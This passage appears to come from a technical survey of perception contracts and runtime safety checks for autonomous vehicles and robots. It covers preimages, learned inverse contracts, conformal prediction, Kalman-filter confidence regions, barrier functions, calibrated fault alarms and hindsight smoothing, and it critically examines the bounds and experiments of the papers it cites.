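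With a constant error bound, the two calculations agree. *GUARDIAN* (2026), a safety filter for systems whose sensor data an attacker may have altered, uses such a bound. It computes the range of estimates consistent with a limited alteration, extends it at both ends by a fixed error, and passes on a command only if it is safe for every state in the extended range. With the constant bound of 10.5 m from the running example, an output of 20 m would leave every state from 9.5 to 30.5 m possible. This interval is about four times as wide as the preimage.

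Preimages can also have gaps. Suppose trees shade the road between 16 and 17 m from the obstacle, and the contract allows an error of 4 m there. An output of 20 then conforms at every distance in that stretch, so its preimage consists of two pieces, 16 to 17 m and 17.73 to 22.78 m. A search that moved outwards from 20 and stopped at the first violation would miss the piece from 16 to 17 m.

When a contract is hard to invert algebraically, we can use set inversion via interval analysis instead. *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance and Explaining Neural Classifier* (2022) describes this method, which Jaulin and Walter introduced in 1993. The algorithm divides the state space into boxes. It accepts a box if every state in it meets the condition, discards the box if none does, and otherwise cuts it in two, until the undecided boxes are small enough. The accepted boxes lie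 inside the preimage, and the accepted and undecided boxes together contain it.

Suppose the output is 20 m and the algorithm searches states from 0 to 40 m. It can discard the box from 0 to 10 m because the smallest error there is 10 m and the largest tolerance is 1.5 m. It can accept the box from 20 to 22.5 m, where the largest error and the smallest tolerance are both 2.5 m. When the boxes are 2.5 m wide, the enclosure runs from 17.5 to 25 m, and halving them again narrows it to 17.5 to 23.75 m. A controller should use this outer enclosure, since it contains the true state whenever the exact preimage does. However, the number of boxes can grow steeply with the number of coordinates.

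### Learning the inverse from data

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, train a network to map an output directly to a set of possible true states, without using a forward contract. Their test case is a quadcopter that must land on a pad whose position it does not know. A camera on the quadcopter photographs a printed marker on the pad, and standard software turns the image into an estimate y of the pad's position. The inverse perception contract takes y and the quadcopter's state s (its position, velocity, attitude and rotation) and returns a set A(s, y) that should contain the pad's true position p. Its error is the probability that p lies outside the set, for situations drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

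The set is always an ellipsoid with centre c and a shape given by a matrix C:

A(s, y) = {p : ‖C(p − c)‖ ≤ 1}

The network has two hidden layers, of 64 and 128 neurons, and outputs twelve numbers, three for c and nine for C. In one dimension, the ellipsoid is an interval of half-width 1/C. In the running example, an exact preimage of 20 would have a half-width of 2.53 and its centre at 20.25 rather than 20, so the network must learn the centre as well as the size.

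The training loss combines a containment term and a size term, balanced by a weight λ. For each training example, let g = ‖C(p − c)‖, which is at most 1 if the ellipsoid contains the pad. The containment term is max(0, (g − 1)/α + 1). It is 1 when the pad lies on the surface, increases as the pad moves outwards, and is zero only when g is at most 1 − α, so that the ellipsoid contains the pad with some margin. The size term is −log|CᵀC|, which equals twice the logarithm of the ellipsoid's volume, apart from a constant. Without it, the network could minimise the loss by predicting an ellipsoid that filled the whole room.

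Sun and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in situations outside the training set. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Nε²),

error ≤ average training loss + (12L/α)·√(k/N) + ε

Here N is the number of training samples, k is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, and L is a limit on how fast g can change as those parameters change. The loss in this formula is the containment term, capped at 1 for each sample.

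The bound has the right form, but it is probably too loose to be useful. Sun and colleagues trained on 5,000 samples. If all twelve numbers of the drone's state are inputs, a network of the stated size has roughly 10,900 parameters, so the middle term is about 17.7 × L/α. An error probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if L/α is below about 0.056, which is unlikely for a neural network. Sun and colleagues report neither L nor α. If the ratio were 1, reducing the middle term to 0.01 would take about 16 billion samples. The proof also requires independent samples, but these came from a drone flying along set paths, so consecutive measurements are similar.

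The evidence that the ellipsoids contain the pad is therefore experimental. Sun and colleagues flew the drone by hand to collect about 300 measurements, and report that the pad lay outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of them. But 0.19% of 300 is only about half a measurement, so either there were more measurements or the percentage comes from some other calculation. Even if the pad had been inside the ellipsoid in all of 300 independent measurements, that would show only, with 95% confidence, that it lies outside less than about 1% of the time.

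Most of the perception error came from poor timing, since the software combined a camera image from one moment with the drone's position at another. Sun and colleagues then tested larger image buffers, which make the camera lag further behind. The training data came from a buffer size of 1, and at sizes 2, 3, 4 and 5 the miss rate rose to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05%. If each extra image in the buffer adds one frame of delay at the camera's 60 frames per second, a drone flying at 1 m/s moves nearly 7 cm during the four extra frames. Sun and colleagues reasonably take the rise as a sign that the ellipsoids are not needlessly large, but it also means that changing one software setting made misses nearly sixty times as frequent.

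The drone used the ellipsoids to decide when to land. If an ellipsoid fitted into a box 10 cm wide, 10 cm long and 5 cm high, the drone flew to the ellipsoid's horizontal centre at the height of its top and switched off its motors there. Otherwise, the drone moved to the near surface of the ellipsoid and measured again. If the last ellipsoid contains the pad, this procedure guarantees that the motors stop within the permitted distance of the pad. In ten trials with the pad at random places, the drone landed safely every time. A baseline that put an ellipsoid of 0.1 mm radius around the estimate, and so always acted on the first measurement, landed safely once.

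The difference is too large to be luck, though a system that fails one time in twenty would also often succeed in all ten trials. The drone is not guaranteed to ever obtain an ellipsoid small enough to land, because a new measurement may be no better than the last. A motion-capture system, which would not be available outdoors, supplied the drone's position and velocity throughout, so only the pad's position was unknown. Velocity matters because the error from a given lag is proportional to speed, and a drone that had to estimate its own velocity would feed a second, uncertain estimate into the inverse contract.

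### Acting on the riskiest state

Miao and colleagues apply the idea to a car that has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle in front. The perception module combines YOLO, a network that finds vehicles in an image, with LaneNet and a depth camera. It outputs the car's heading relative to the lane and its distances from the lane centre and the vehicle in front.

Miao and colleagues define the preimage exactly, as above, but consider it too complex to calculate and learn it with a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has fixed weights and gives one answer to each input. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights, so each query draws new weights and gives a slightly different answer. At every time step the correction works as follows:

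1. Query the network N times with the current output, which gives N candidate states.
2. Drop the candidates outside the invariant set R.
3. Pick the remaining candidate with the highest risk J.
4. Give the controller the output that a perfect sensor would report in that state.

The theorem behind this requires that if J(x₁) ≥ J(x₂), any command that keeps the system in R from x₁ also keeps it in R from x₂. The true state starts in R, and it lies in the preimage because the perception module conforms, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. The controller is safe with perfect perception, so its command would keep the system in R from the chosen state. By the property of J, that command also keeps the system in R from the true state. The same argument applies at the next step.

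The running example satisfies all of these conditions. A nearer obstacle is riskier, and a brake command that is safe at 16 m is also safe at 20 m. If a controller designed to brake at 15 m receives the near end of the preimage instead of y, it brakes at outputs of 17 or less, just as the example's controller does.

Steering is harder to fit into this scheme. Miao and colleagues use distance from the lane centre to illustrate risk, but a car near the left edge must steer right, and the same command would send a car near the right edge out of its lane. Ranking states by distance from the centre therefore cannot satisfy the condition for both cars. This is not a problem if all the candidate states lie on one side of the centre, which depends on how wide the set is.

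The risk function in the experiments combines three dangers:

J = max( 0.2/|θ − π/2|, 0.4/|d_L − L/2|, 0.4/|d_F − W| )

Here θ is the heading relative to the lane, d_L the distance from the lane centre, L the lane width, d_F the distance to the vehicle in front and W the length of a vehicle. Miao and colleagues chose the weights by trial so that J would meet the condition, but states that break it are easy to find. For example, suppose the lane is 3.5 m wide and both candidate cars point straight ahead. The first is in the centre of the lane and 4 m from contact with the vehicle in front, which gives J = 0.4/1.75 = 0.23. The second is 0.25 m off centre and 8 m from contact, which gives J = 0.4/1.5 = 0.27. The rule selects the second, and a braking command suited to an 8 m gap may be too weak for a 4 m gap.

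Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on 54 scenarios that combine three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. For training, they used 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states from three hours of simulated driving in 20 weather conditions, setting aside a fifth of the pairs for validation. When the controllers received the true state, all 54 runs were safe. With the camera's raw outputs, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or outside the lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and kept the nine clear-weather runs safe. Corrected runs took on average 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception.

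In the 12 remaining failures, the logged true states were outside the learned set, so the theorem's main condition did not hold. In separate scenarios not used to train the network, the learned set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. Miao and colleagues regard this as a limitation of any method that learns the set from data.

However, a missed state cannot be the whole explanation. If misses were independent, a run of 100 steps would have about a one in ten thousand chance of containing none, and the runs in the study were longer. Real misses probably come in clusters, but many of the 33 recovered runs must still have contained some. The theorem does not cover those runs, so their safety is an experimental result.

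The failures also depend on the controller. Nine of the 12 occurred with the controller based on Pure Pursuit, a method that steers towards a point some distance ahead, and none with a simpler geometric controller tested with the same roads, weather and perception module. Either some controllers tolerate a missed state better, or they keep the car in states where misses are rarer. Seven of the 12 failures were on the road that curves left. The worst fog and rain account for four failures and the second worst for one, so failures did not rise steadily as the weather got worse.

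### Why neither method raises an alarm

Both studies use a set of possible states to limit harm. Sun's drone takes another measurement when the set is large, and Miao's car drives as if the worst state in the set were the true one. Neither system can detect when the true state is outside the set.

The camera lag shows why, because the drone's ellipsoid depends on the estimate and the drone's own state, not on the buffer size. Given the same inputs, the network returns the same ellipsoid at a buffer size of 5 as at 1, although the pad lies outside it far more often at 5. A large ellipsoid means that errors were large in similar situations during training, not that the situation has changed. The dangerous case is a small ellipsoid in the wrong place, because the drone then lands. Sun and colleagues needed to know where the pad was to measure the rising error, and Miao and colleagues needed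 the simulator's record of the true states to explain their failures.

Like the consistent set, a preimage cannot serve as the candidate set C for the three verdicts, since every state in it satisfies the contract. A learned set might contain states that violate the contract, but it depends on the camera still behaving as it did in training. *ATOM-CBF* partly addresses this weakness by estimating the perception module's uncertainty on measurements unlike its training data and making the controller more conservative when that uncertainty is high. This helps with fog or an unknown type of road, but it may miss a camera that has slipped in its mount, because the images may still look ordinary.

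### What an average probability hides

Even when conditions stay the same, a learned set may be unreliable exactly where it matters. Sun and colleagues define the error as an average over all situations, weighted by how often they occur. For a learned set S(y), this is a different requirement from one that has to hold at every true state:

- **On average:** P(x ∈ S(y)) ≥ 1 − α, where both x and y vary at random.
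- **At every state:** P(x ∈ S(y) | x) ≥ 1 − α for each x, where only y varies.

Suppose that the true distance exceeds 15 m in 98% of the training samples in the running example. An inverse contract that contains the true distance whenever it exceeds 15 m, and never otherwise, has an average coverage of 98%, yet it fails at every distance where the vehicle should already be braking. If the vehicle moves from the motorway to city traffic and spends half its time within 15 m of an obstacle, the contract's coverage falls to 50%, although neither the camera nor the network has changed.

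Training can produce this pattern by itself. If an output of 20 m nearly always came from distances between 19 and 21 m, a penalty on set size favours that narrow interval, because adding a rare distance would enlarge the set for every sample with the same output. If the true distance is 18 m and the camera reports 20 m, the error of 2 m is within the 2.3 m that the contract allows, so the output conforms. The learned set still excludes the true distance, which an exact preimage would include.

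*Optimization-based frequentist confidence intervals for functionals in constrained inverse problems* (2023) makes the same distinction for Bayesian methods, which combine data with a prior, an assumed distribution of the true values. If the prior is right, these methods can give the stated coverage on average, but not necessarily at each true value. *Trustworthy scientific inference with generative models* (2025) adds that learned sets have the same limitation even when the training data and the later application have the same distribution. More data of the same kind therefore do not remove the problem.

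Reliable coverage at every output cannot be guaranteed without assumptions about the data, even though the vehicle knows the output. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why. It illustrates the problem with a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25. To rule out such failures for every possible input, a method would have to return intervals of infinite expected length at almost every value of a continuous input. This is because no training example has exactly the same value as the new one, and without an assumption of smoothness, the errors there might be quite different.

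Barber and colleagues also examine a weaker requirement, coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. A trivial way to meet it is to limit misses to at most αδ of all cases, because they then cannot exceed a fraction α of any such group, even if they all fall into it. Barber and colleagues prove that no assumption-free method does essentially better. For the 2% of samples within 15 m, a miss rate of at most 5% would thus require an overall miss rate of at most 0.1%. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent test measurements without a miss, ten times as many as Sun and colleagues made.

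A practical compromise is to divide the inputs into a fixed number of bins and guarantee average coverage in each. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, point out that every bin then needs enough observations, so dividing a small data set finely gives little useful information. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the state space in a similar way and computes an error bound for each region. Such bins could separate the last 15 m from the rest of the approach, but misses could still cluster inside one bin.

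Inverting a forward contract avoids part of the difficulty. *Simulator-Based Inference with Waldo* (2022) uses Neyman inversion, the classical form of this idea. It tests whether the observation would be too unusual under each possible true value and keeps the values that pass. A preimage is built the same way, with y ∈ M(x) as the test. If the module's output lies in M(x) with probability at least 1 − α at every state x, the preimage contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α at every state, because the two events are identical. This guarantee doesn't depend on how often each state occurs, so it would still hold after a move from the motorway to city traffic, as long as the camera's errors at each distance stayed the same.

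This advantage requires a forward contract that holds with the stated probability at each state. LearnContract, the sampling procedure of Li and colleagues, establishes that probability only as an average over the states it sampled, so the forward contract already has the same weakness before it is inverted. A lagging camera or a slipped mount changes the errors themselves, which invalidates a forward contract as much as a learned inverse.

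Coverage at every state also doesn't establish how likely the set is to contain the true state given a particular output. Suppose a vehicle is 50 m from the obstacle in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 10 m from it in the other, and its camera conforms 99% of the time at both distances. If the camera reports 10 m whenever it fails at 50 m and whenever it conforms at 10 m, about 91% of its 10 m outputs come from a vehicle that is 50 m away, even though the preimage of 10 runs from 8.6 to 11.7 m. Calculating this percentage requires knowing how likely each distance was before the camera reported anything.

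## Checking the bound over a state estimator's confidence region

A state estimator, such as a Kalman filter, tracks how likely each distance is, using the vehicle's motion, earlier measurements and the latest output. From this it computes a confidence region, a set that contains the true state with a stated probability, often 95%. The region can serve as the candidate set C for the three verdicts, provided the stated probability is right. That is hard to ensure when the estimator relies on the camera under test.

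### Testing every state in the region

Suppose an estimator places the vehicle between 18 and 22 m from the obstacle with 95% confidence. The check compares the output with the contract at every distance in that interval:

- **y = 20 is satisfied throughout.** The error is at most 2 m, and the contract allows at least 2.3 m.
- **y = 25 is violated throughout.** Even at 22 m the error is 3 m, and the contract allows only 2.7 m.
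- **y = 23 is undecided.** The output conforms at distances of 20.5 m or more, but not at 20 m or less.

For an interval from L to U, checking the two endpoints is enough. The verdict is "satisfied" if y lies between 0.9U − 0.5 and 1.1L + 0.5, "violated" if y is below 0.9L − 0.5 or above 1.1U + 0.5, and "undecided" otherwise. With L = 18 m and U = 22 m, the verdict is "satisfied" for outputs from 19.3 to 20.3 m and "violated" for outputs below 15.7 m or above 24.7 m.

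If the interval has centre c and half-width w, the range of outputs confirmed to satisfy the contract is 2(0.5 + 0.1c − w) wide. No output can be confirmed once w exceeds 0.5 + 0.1c, the tolerance at the centre. Confirming the contract therefore requires an estimator that locates the vehicle at least as precisely as the contract requires of the camera. A wide interval can still reveal a violation if the error is large enough.

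### Misses and false alarms

At ten checks a second, a 5% miss rate means that an interval fails to contain the true distance once every two seconds on average. A ten-second approach involves 100 checks and about five misses. If the misses were independent, the chance of an approach with no misses would be 0.6%. For a 95% chance that all 100 intervals contain the true distance, each would need a miss probability of about 0.05%.

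In practice, misses come in runs, because the estimator carries its error from one step to the next. A 5% miss rate may mean 20 misses in a row every 40 seconds. This clustering leaves more approaches free of misses, but a single run can last the whole braking phase. Runs also make the usual remedy of waiting for three alarms in succession ineffective. If misses were independent, three in a row would have a probability of about one in 8,000, but within a run they are almost certain.

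Even with a 5% miss rate, most alarms can be false. Suppose the camera violates the contract once in 1,000 outputs, and one in ten of the intervals that miss the true state is so far off that a conforming output appears to violate the contract. In 1,000 checks, there would be about five false alarms and at most one correct one.

### Kalman filters and circular evidence

A Kalman filter describes the state by an estimate x̂ and a variance P, which becomes a covariance matrix when there are several coordinates. It repeats two operations:

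1. **Predict.** Move x̂ according to the motion model, which in the running example means subtracting 2 m, and increase P by Q, the variance of the disturbance.
2. **Update.** Compute the gain K = P/(P + R), where R is the variance of the camera's error. Then replace x̂ with x̂ + K(y − x̂) and P with (1 − K)P.

The 95% region is x̂ ± 1.96√P, so the interval from 18 to 22 m corresponds to an estimate of 20 m and a standard deviation of about 1 m. With several coordinates, the region is the ellipsoid of points x for which (x − x̂)ᵀP⁻¹(x − x̂) is below a constant (5.99 for two coordinates).

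This region has the stated coverage if the motion model is linear and all errors are independent from step to step and normally distributed with mean zero and variances Q and R. Camera errors often persist over many frames, which violates the independence condition. With fixed Q and R, P does not depend on the outputs, so the region is the same size for a broken camera as for a perfect one.

Testing an output against an estimate that already includes it makes the check circular. Suppose the prediction is 20 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and an engineer treats the contract's tolerance of 2.5 m as two standard deviations of camera error. The camera then reports 25 m. This output violates the bound everywhere in the predicted interval, 18.0 to 22.0 m. The gain is 0.39, so the update moves the estimate to 21.95 m and the interval to between 20.4 and 23.5 m. The verdict then becomes "undecided",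 because an output of 25 m conforms if the true distance is 23.5 m but not if it is 20.4 m.

Engineers can avoid this by comparing the output with the prediction, as innovation tests do, but the prediction still depends on the same camera's earlier outputs. If the camera always reads 4 m too long, each update moves the estimate towards the wrong distance. With a steady gain of 0.39, an initially correct estimate is 3.7 m too long after five outputs. Soon the region is centred near the output, and the check returns "satisfied" at every step, although the contract allows an error of only 2.5 m at 20 m. The consistent-set test also fails to detect this offset, but it does not return "satisfied".

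An independent source removes the circularity if its region keeps its coverage however large the camera's error is. A radar that places the vehicle between 19 and 21 m reveals the 4 m offset immediately, because the camera's output of 24 m exceeds the 23.6 m that the contract allows at 21 m. The radar needs its own filter, because the camera's error would still shift the region if one filter combined both sensors. Separate filters are not enough if a common cause, such as heavy spray, disturbs both sensors in the same way.

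### Regions calibrated on labelled data

Conformal prediction takes the coverage from labelled data instead of an assumed error distribution. It works with any estimator:

1. Collect n calibration pairs, each an estimate and the true state, that played no part in training.
2. Give each pair a score that measures how wrong the estimate is, such as |x̂ − x|.
3. For a permitted miss probability α, let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
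4. For a new estimate, return every state whose score would be at most q.

The guarantee requires the new pair to be exchangeable with the calibration pairs, meaning that every order of the n + 1 pairs is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank. With 99 pairs and α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest score, and the new score is at most q with probability at least 95%. For α = 5%, the method needs at least 19 pairs. With fewer, it returns the whole state space.

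*Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2024) applies this to a problem close to the running example, estimating the distance to the car in front. Several neural networks process images from two cameras and together give an estimate μ and a rough uncertainty σ. The score is |μ − d|/σ, where d is the true distance, so the region is μ ± qσ and widens when the networks disagree. The calibration distances come from a simulator with fixed settings, so the calibration data are exchangeable with further data from the same settings.

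The controller also needs the relative speed, which it computes from two successive distance estimates. Both intervals must contain the true distance, so the guarantee falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, or 90% for α = 5%. The controller then predicts a range of distances for each future step and chooses accelerations that keep the whole range safe. The 90% guarantee applies to a complete plan because the motion equations contain no disturbance, but they assume that the car in front keeps a constant speed, which is false when it brakes. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky also report safe distances in experiments under conditions unlike the training data, but the guarantee doesn't cover these because exchangeability fails.

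If the conformal interval is centred on the output under test, the check can never return "violated", because the interval includes x = y. It returns "satisfied" if the half-width is at most (0.5 + 0.1y)/1.1, which is 2.27 m for an output of 20, so it tests only the width of the interval. A "satisfied" verdict still has statistical support, because the width comes from comparisons with true distances. But if the camera slips in its mount after calibration, the interval shifts with the output and the verdict may stay the same.

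The coverage is also an average over states, with the weakness already described for inverse perception contracts: the misses may all occur close to the obstacle. Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, seek a bound for every state. They fix a state x, collect repeated measurements there and compute a conformal limit on the error. This limit says where the estimate will lie for a known state, whereas the controller needs to know where the state lies for a known estimate. They therefore repeat the calibration at every point of a grid, chosen so that each state lies within ε of a grid point, and use the bound

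error ≤ largest limit at any grid point + (L₁L₂ + 1)ε

Here L₁ limits how fast the sensor data change with the state, and L₂ limits how fast the network's estimate changes with the sensor data. With probability at least 1 − α, the true state then lies within this distance of the estimate, wherever the vehicle is. Extending the bound from a grid point to nearby states also requires the sensor noise to be similar at both, because L₁ and L₂ do not limit how much noisier the sensor data can be between grid points.

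The grid can require many measurements. If L₁L₂ is 20 and the grid may add at most 0.5 m to the bound, the grid points must be less than 5 cm apart. Covering 100 m then takes about 2,100 points, or about 40,000 measurements at 19 per point. The result is a single constant for the whole state space, so large errors at long range also widen the region near the obstacle.

Yang and colleagues designed their controller for a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. The controller takes a new measurement before the car's movement and the estimation error together could exceed a chosen limit. Each interval between measurements is safe with probability at least 1 − α, and m intervals are all safe with probability at least (1 − α)ᵐ. Guaranteeing 95% safety over 100 intervals requires an α of about 0.05%, and therefore almost 2,000 calibration measurements at each grid point.

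More recent work uses the region to restrict the system's actions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* combines conformal sets with a shield, which removes unsafe actions from an agent's choices, and applies the method to an aircraft on a taxiway. The paper describes the coverage as holding for each observation, but standard conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over observations, and the result by Barber and colleagues applies here too.

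A controller also influences which states the vehicle visits, so the data from a drive may differ from the calibration data even if the camera and the weather are the same. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for robots that navigate with pre-trained object detectors, using a calibration meant to remain valid when the distribution of visited states changes. For differences between a simulator and the real world, the survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends robust conformal prediction, which enlarges the region to allow for a change in distribution up to a limit that the user must choose.

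### Planning to stay where the bound is valid

Engineers can also restrict the vehicle to states where they have measured the perception error. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2020) does this for linear systems by designing a safe set and a controller around a learned perception module. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) extends the approach to robots with nonlinear dynamics whose images reveal only part of the state, such as position but not speed.

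They first define a trusted domain, in which training data cover the perception module's inputs and both the controller and the estimator provably work. One of their three error bounds uses the module's errors eᵢ at the training states xᵢ:

error at x ≤ the smallest value of eᵢ + L·‖x − xᵢ‖ over all training states

where L limits how fast the error changes with the state. If the error is 0.3 m at a distance of 20 m and L is 0.1, the error at 21 m is at most 0.4 m. This is a state-dependent error bound built directly from data. The other two bounds are a constant for the whole domain, and the largest training error near the planned path plus a fixed margin.

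The state estimate comes from an observer, a program that simulates the robot's motion and corrects the simulation with each measurement. Chou and colleagues design it by contraction theory, so that the distance d between the estimate and the true state shrinks at a rate λ unless new errors enlarge it. If w limits the combined effect of perception error, sensor noise and disturbances, then

d(t) ≤ d(0)·e^(−λt) + (w/λ)·(1 − e^(−λt))

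With λ = 0.6 per second, the value used for a simulated car, 30% of the initial error remains after two seconds, and the bound on the total error approaches w/λ. A similar inequality bounds how far the robot strays from its planned path. Before the robot moves, the two inequalities together give two tubes around the path, one for the true state and one for the estimate.

These tubes are valid only if the perception bound holds, and the bound holds only in the trusted domain. The planner therefore accepts a path only if the tubes stay inside the domain and the true state's tube avoids all obstacles. The robot then never reaches a state where the bound is unknown, as long as its starting error is within the stated limit.

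Chou and colleagues compared their planner with one that ignored the trusted domain and one that assumed perfect knowledge of the state. The table shows how many simulated runs left their computed tubes.

| Task | Runs | Full method | Domain ignored | Perfect state assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car among obstacles | 150 | 0 | 90 (true state), 101 (estimate) | 60 (true state) |
| Quadrotor | 150 | 0 | 61 (true state), 76 (estimate) | 142 (true state) |
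| Robot arm | 100 | 0 | 0 (true state), 44 (estimate) | not tested |

Both of the simpler planners crashed in some car and quadrotor runs, though leaving a tube does not always lead to a crash. The arm had to estimate the orientation of a rubber duck in its gripper to within 0.1 radians. The full method succeeded in all 100 runs, the planner without the domain in 79, and an arm that stayed still in 7. In one failure, the arm moved so close to the camera that the duck left the picture.

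Zero failures in 150 runs gives 95% confidence that the failure rate on similar tasks is below about 2%. The quadrotor and arm images contained no sensor noise, and the constants in the bounds are estimates from samples that reach their stated confidence only with unlimited data. The tubes can't be used to test the perception bound during operation, because calculating them requires assuming that the bound holds. Fog, for example, could invalidate the bound while every planned state remained inside the trusted domain.

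### Acting safely without a verdict

As with preimages, a controller can act on the whole region without determining whether the contract holds. Measurement-robust control barrier functions provide commands that are safe for every state in the region. A control barrier function h is positive in safe states and zero on the boundary of the safe set. The controller must limit how fast h decreases, and this limit shrinks to zero at the boundary.

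Suppose the controller can set the speed v directly and must stay 3 m from the obstacle. With h = x − 3, the condition is v ≤ γ(x − 3), where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. With γ = 0.5 per second, the vehicle may travel at 8.5 m/s when it is 20 m away. If the estimate x̂ can be wrong by up to ε, the measurement-robust condition is

v ≤ γ(x̂ − 3 − ε)

For the region from 18 to 22 m, x̂ is 20, ε is 2 and the speed limit falls to 7.5 m/s, which is exactly the limit at 18 m. In general, the method subtracts a margin proportional to ε, and part of this margin may grow with the strength of the command.

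*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) lets ε depend on the measurement, which the controller knows. If a contract's tolerance depends on the true state, we therefore first have to compute the preimage of the measurement, which is the set of true states the contract allows for it. For an output of 20 m, the farthest state in the preimage is 2.78 m away. Using that distance as a symmetric margin gives a speed limit of 7.1 m/s, which is slightly too cautious because the margin includes a distance of 17.2 m, which the contract rules out.

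They tested the method on a Segway that drove at 1 m/s towards a limit 2 m from its starting point. In simulation, they made the position estimate 0.4 m too short. The Segway crossed the limit after 3 seconds without the margin, but stopped in time with a margin based on ε = 0.4 m. The real Segway, which used a stereo camera, crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds without the margin and stayed safe with it. In the unsafe run, the estimated position never crossed the limit, so a monitor that checked only the estimate would have missed the violation. The 0.4 m came from a comparison with a motion-capture system, and the guarantee fails if the camera's error exceeds it.

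*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) constructs barrier functions that can be designed without knowing the size of the uncertainty. This helps when no reliable ε is available, but not when a vehicle's only camera may be wrong by any amount.

### Calibrating an alarm for errors above the bound

The trusted-domain planner and the barrier functions rely on the error staying within its bound. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, plan for the case where the error exceeds it. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly plans the next several steps and carries out only the first. Their version also maintains a fallback plan that reaches a safe resting state using only measurements that do not depend on the learned perception module. For instance, a drone may land in a field but not on a busy road, so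 it crosses the road only when it can still reach a safe landing place.

The system switches to the fallback when a monitor raises an alarm. The monitor receives an anomaly score, in this case how badly a neural network trained on normal images reconstructs the current one. The score alone does not show whether the error exceeds the bound, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate the alarm on runs with known true states:

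1. Record complete runs, including the true state, the estimate and the anomaly score at each step.
2. In each run, find the first step at which the perception error exceeds the bound.
3. Collect the anomaly scores from those first faults, leaving out runs without a fault.
4. Set the alarm threshold so that all but a fraction δ of these scores would trigger it.

With 49 recorded faults and δ = 10%, the alarm sounds for any score above the fifth lowest. A new first fault is equally likely to fall into any of the 50 gaps around the recorded scores, and five of these gaps lie below the threshold, so the probability of a miss is 10%. The general limit that Sinha and colleagues prove is

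P(no alarm by the first fault, given a fault) ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + D

where N is the number of recorded faults and D measures how much new faults differ in distribution from recorded ones. Because each run contributes only its first fault, correlations between successive frames do not matter. The guarantee covers a whole run, which avoids the problem of a 5% miss rate at every check.

This method was tested on a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 m of a runway's centre line. The perception network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, but the test runs could also include rain, snow or darkness. An error counted as a fault if it exceeded 1.3 m in position or 7 degrees in heading, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. After calibration on 100 runs, the miss rate in 900 further runs stayed within the permitted limit for every δ, and there were almost no false alarms even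 at a permitted miss rate of 5%. At a permitted miss rate of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

The term D limits what the alarm can guarantee. If all recorded faults come from bad weather, D may be close to 1 for a different fault, such as a camera slipping in its mount, and the inequality then gives no useful limit. D can be zero if new runs come from the same mix of environments as the calibration runs, and the calibration runs used the same controller, with an alarm based on the true state.

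Sinha and colleagues use a constant error bound, but their calibration would also work for a state-dependent one. In the running example, a recorded output would count as a fault if |y − x| exceeded 0.5 + 0.1x, which engineers can check because the calibration data include x. During operation, the monitor would still use only the anomaly score. But the fallback plan would have to change, because it must remain safe for every error the contract allows at each distance.

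## Judging earlier outputs from later observations

The alarm designed by Sinha and colleagues needs recorded runs that include the true state. A vehicle in operation has no such record, but a few seconds after a perception output, the vehicle often has much better evidence of where it was at the time. A hindsight check reconstructs the earlier state from later observations and tests the earlier output against that reconstruction.

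Later observations tend to be better because range errors usually shrink on approach. In the running example, an output of 20 m leaves an interval about 5 m wide for the true distance, while an output of 4 m leaves one 1.8 m wide. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2022) explains that laser scanners (LiDAR) receive far fewer returns from small or distant objects. Later observations can also show objects that were hidden earlier. *MotionSync* (Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues, 2026) shows a car from the public driving dataset KITTI that disappears behind an obstruction for a few frames. The onboard tracker extrapolates its path and drifts away from the real car, and only the car's reappearance shows where it must have been. Several views from different angles also limit an object's past position and size more tightly than one view.

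### The fixed-lag smoother

A filter estimates the present state from the data so far, whereas a smoother estimates a past state from data on both sides of it. A fixed-lag smoother always waits the same number of steps, L, so at step t it delivers its estimate for step t − L. To check an old output with it, one proceeds as follows:

1. **Forward.** Run a Kalman filter through the data, but skip the update at the disputed step, so that the output under test can't influence the result.
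2. **Backward.** Start from the newest estimate and use it to correct the one before, then repeat until the disputed step.
3. **Compare.** Test the old output at every state in the smoothed confidence region, which gives one of the three verdicts.

The standard backward pass is the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother from the 1960s. Let x̂ and P be the forward estimate and its variance at one step, x̂⁻ and P⁻ the filter's prediction for the next step, and x̂ₛ and Pₛ the smoothed values at that next step. For a vehicle with one coordinate that moves a known distance plus a disturbance, the correction is

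A = P/P⁻

smoothed estimate = x̂ + A(x̂ₛ − x̂⁻)

smoothed variance = P + A²(Pₛ − P⁻)

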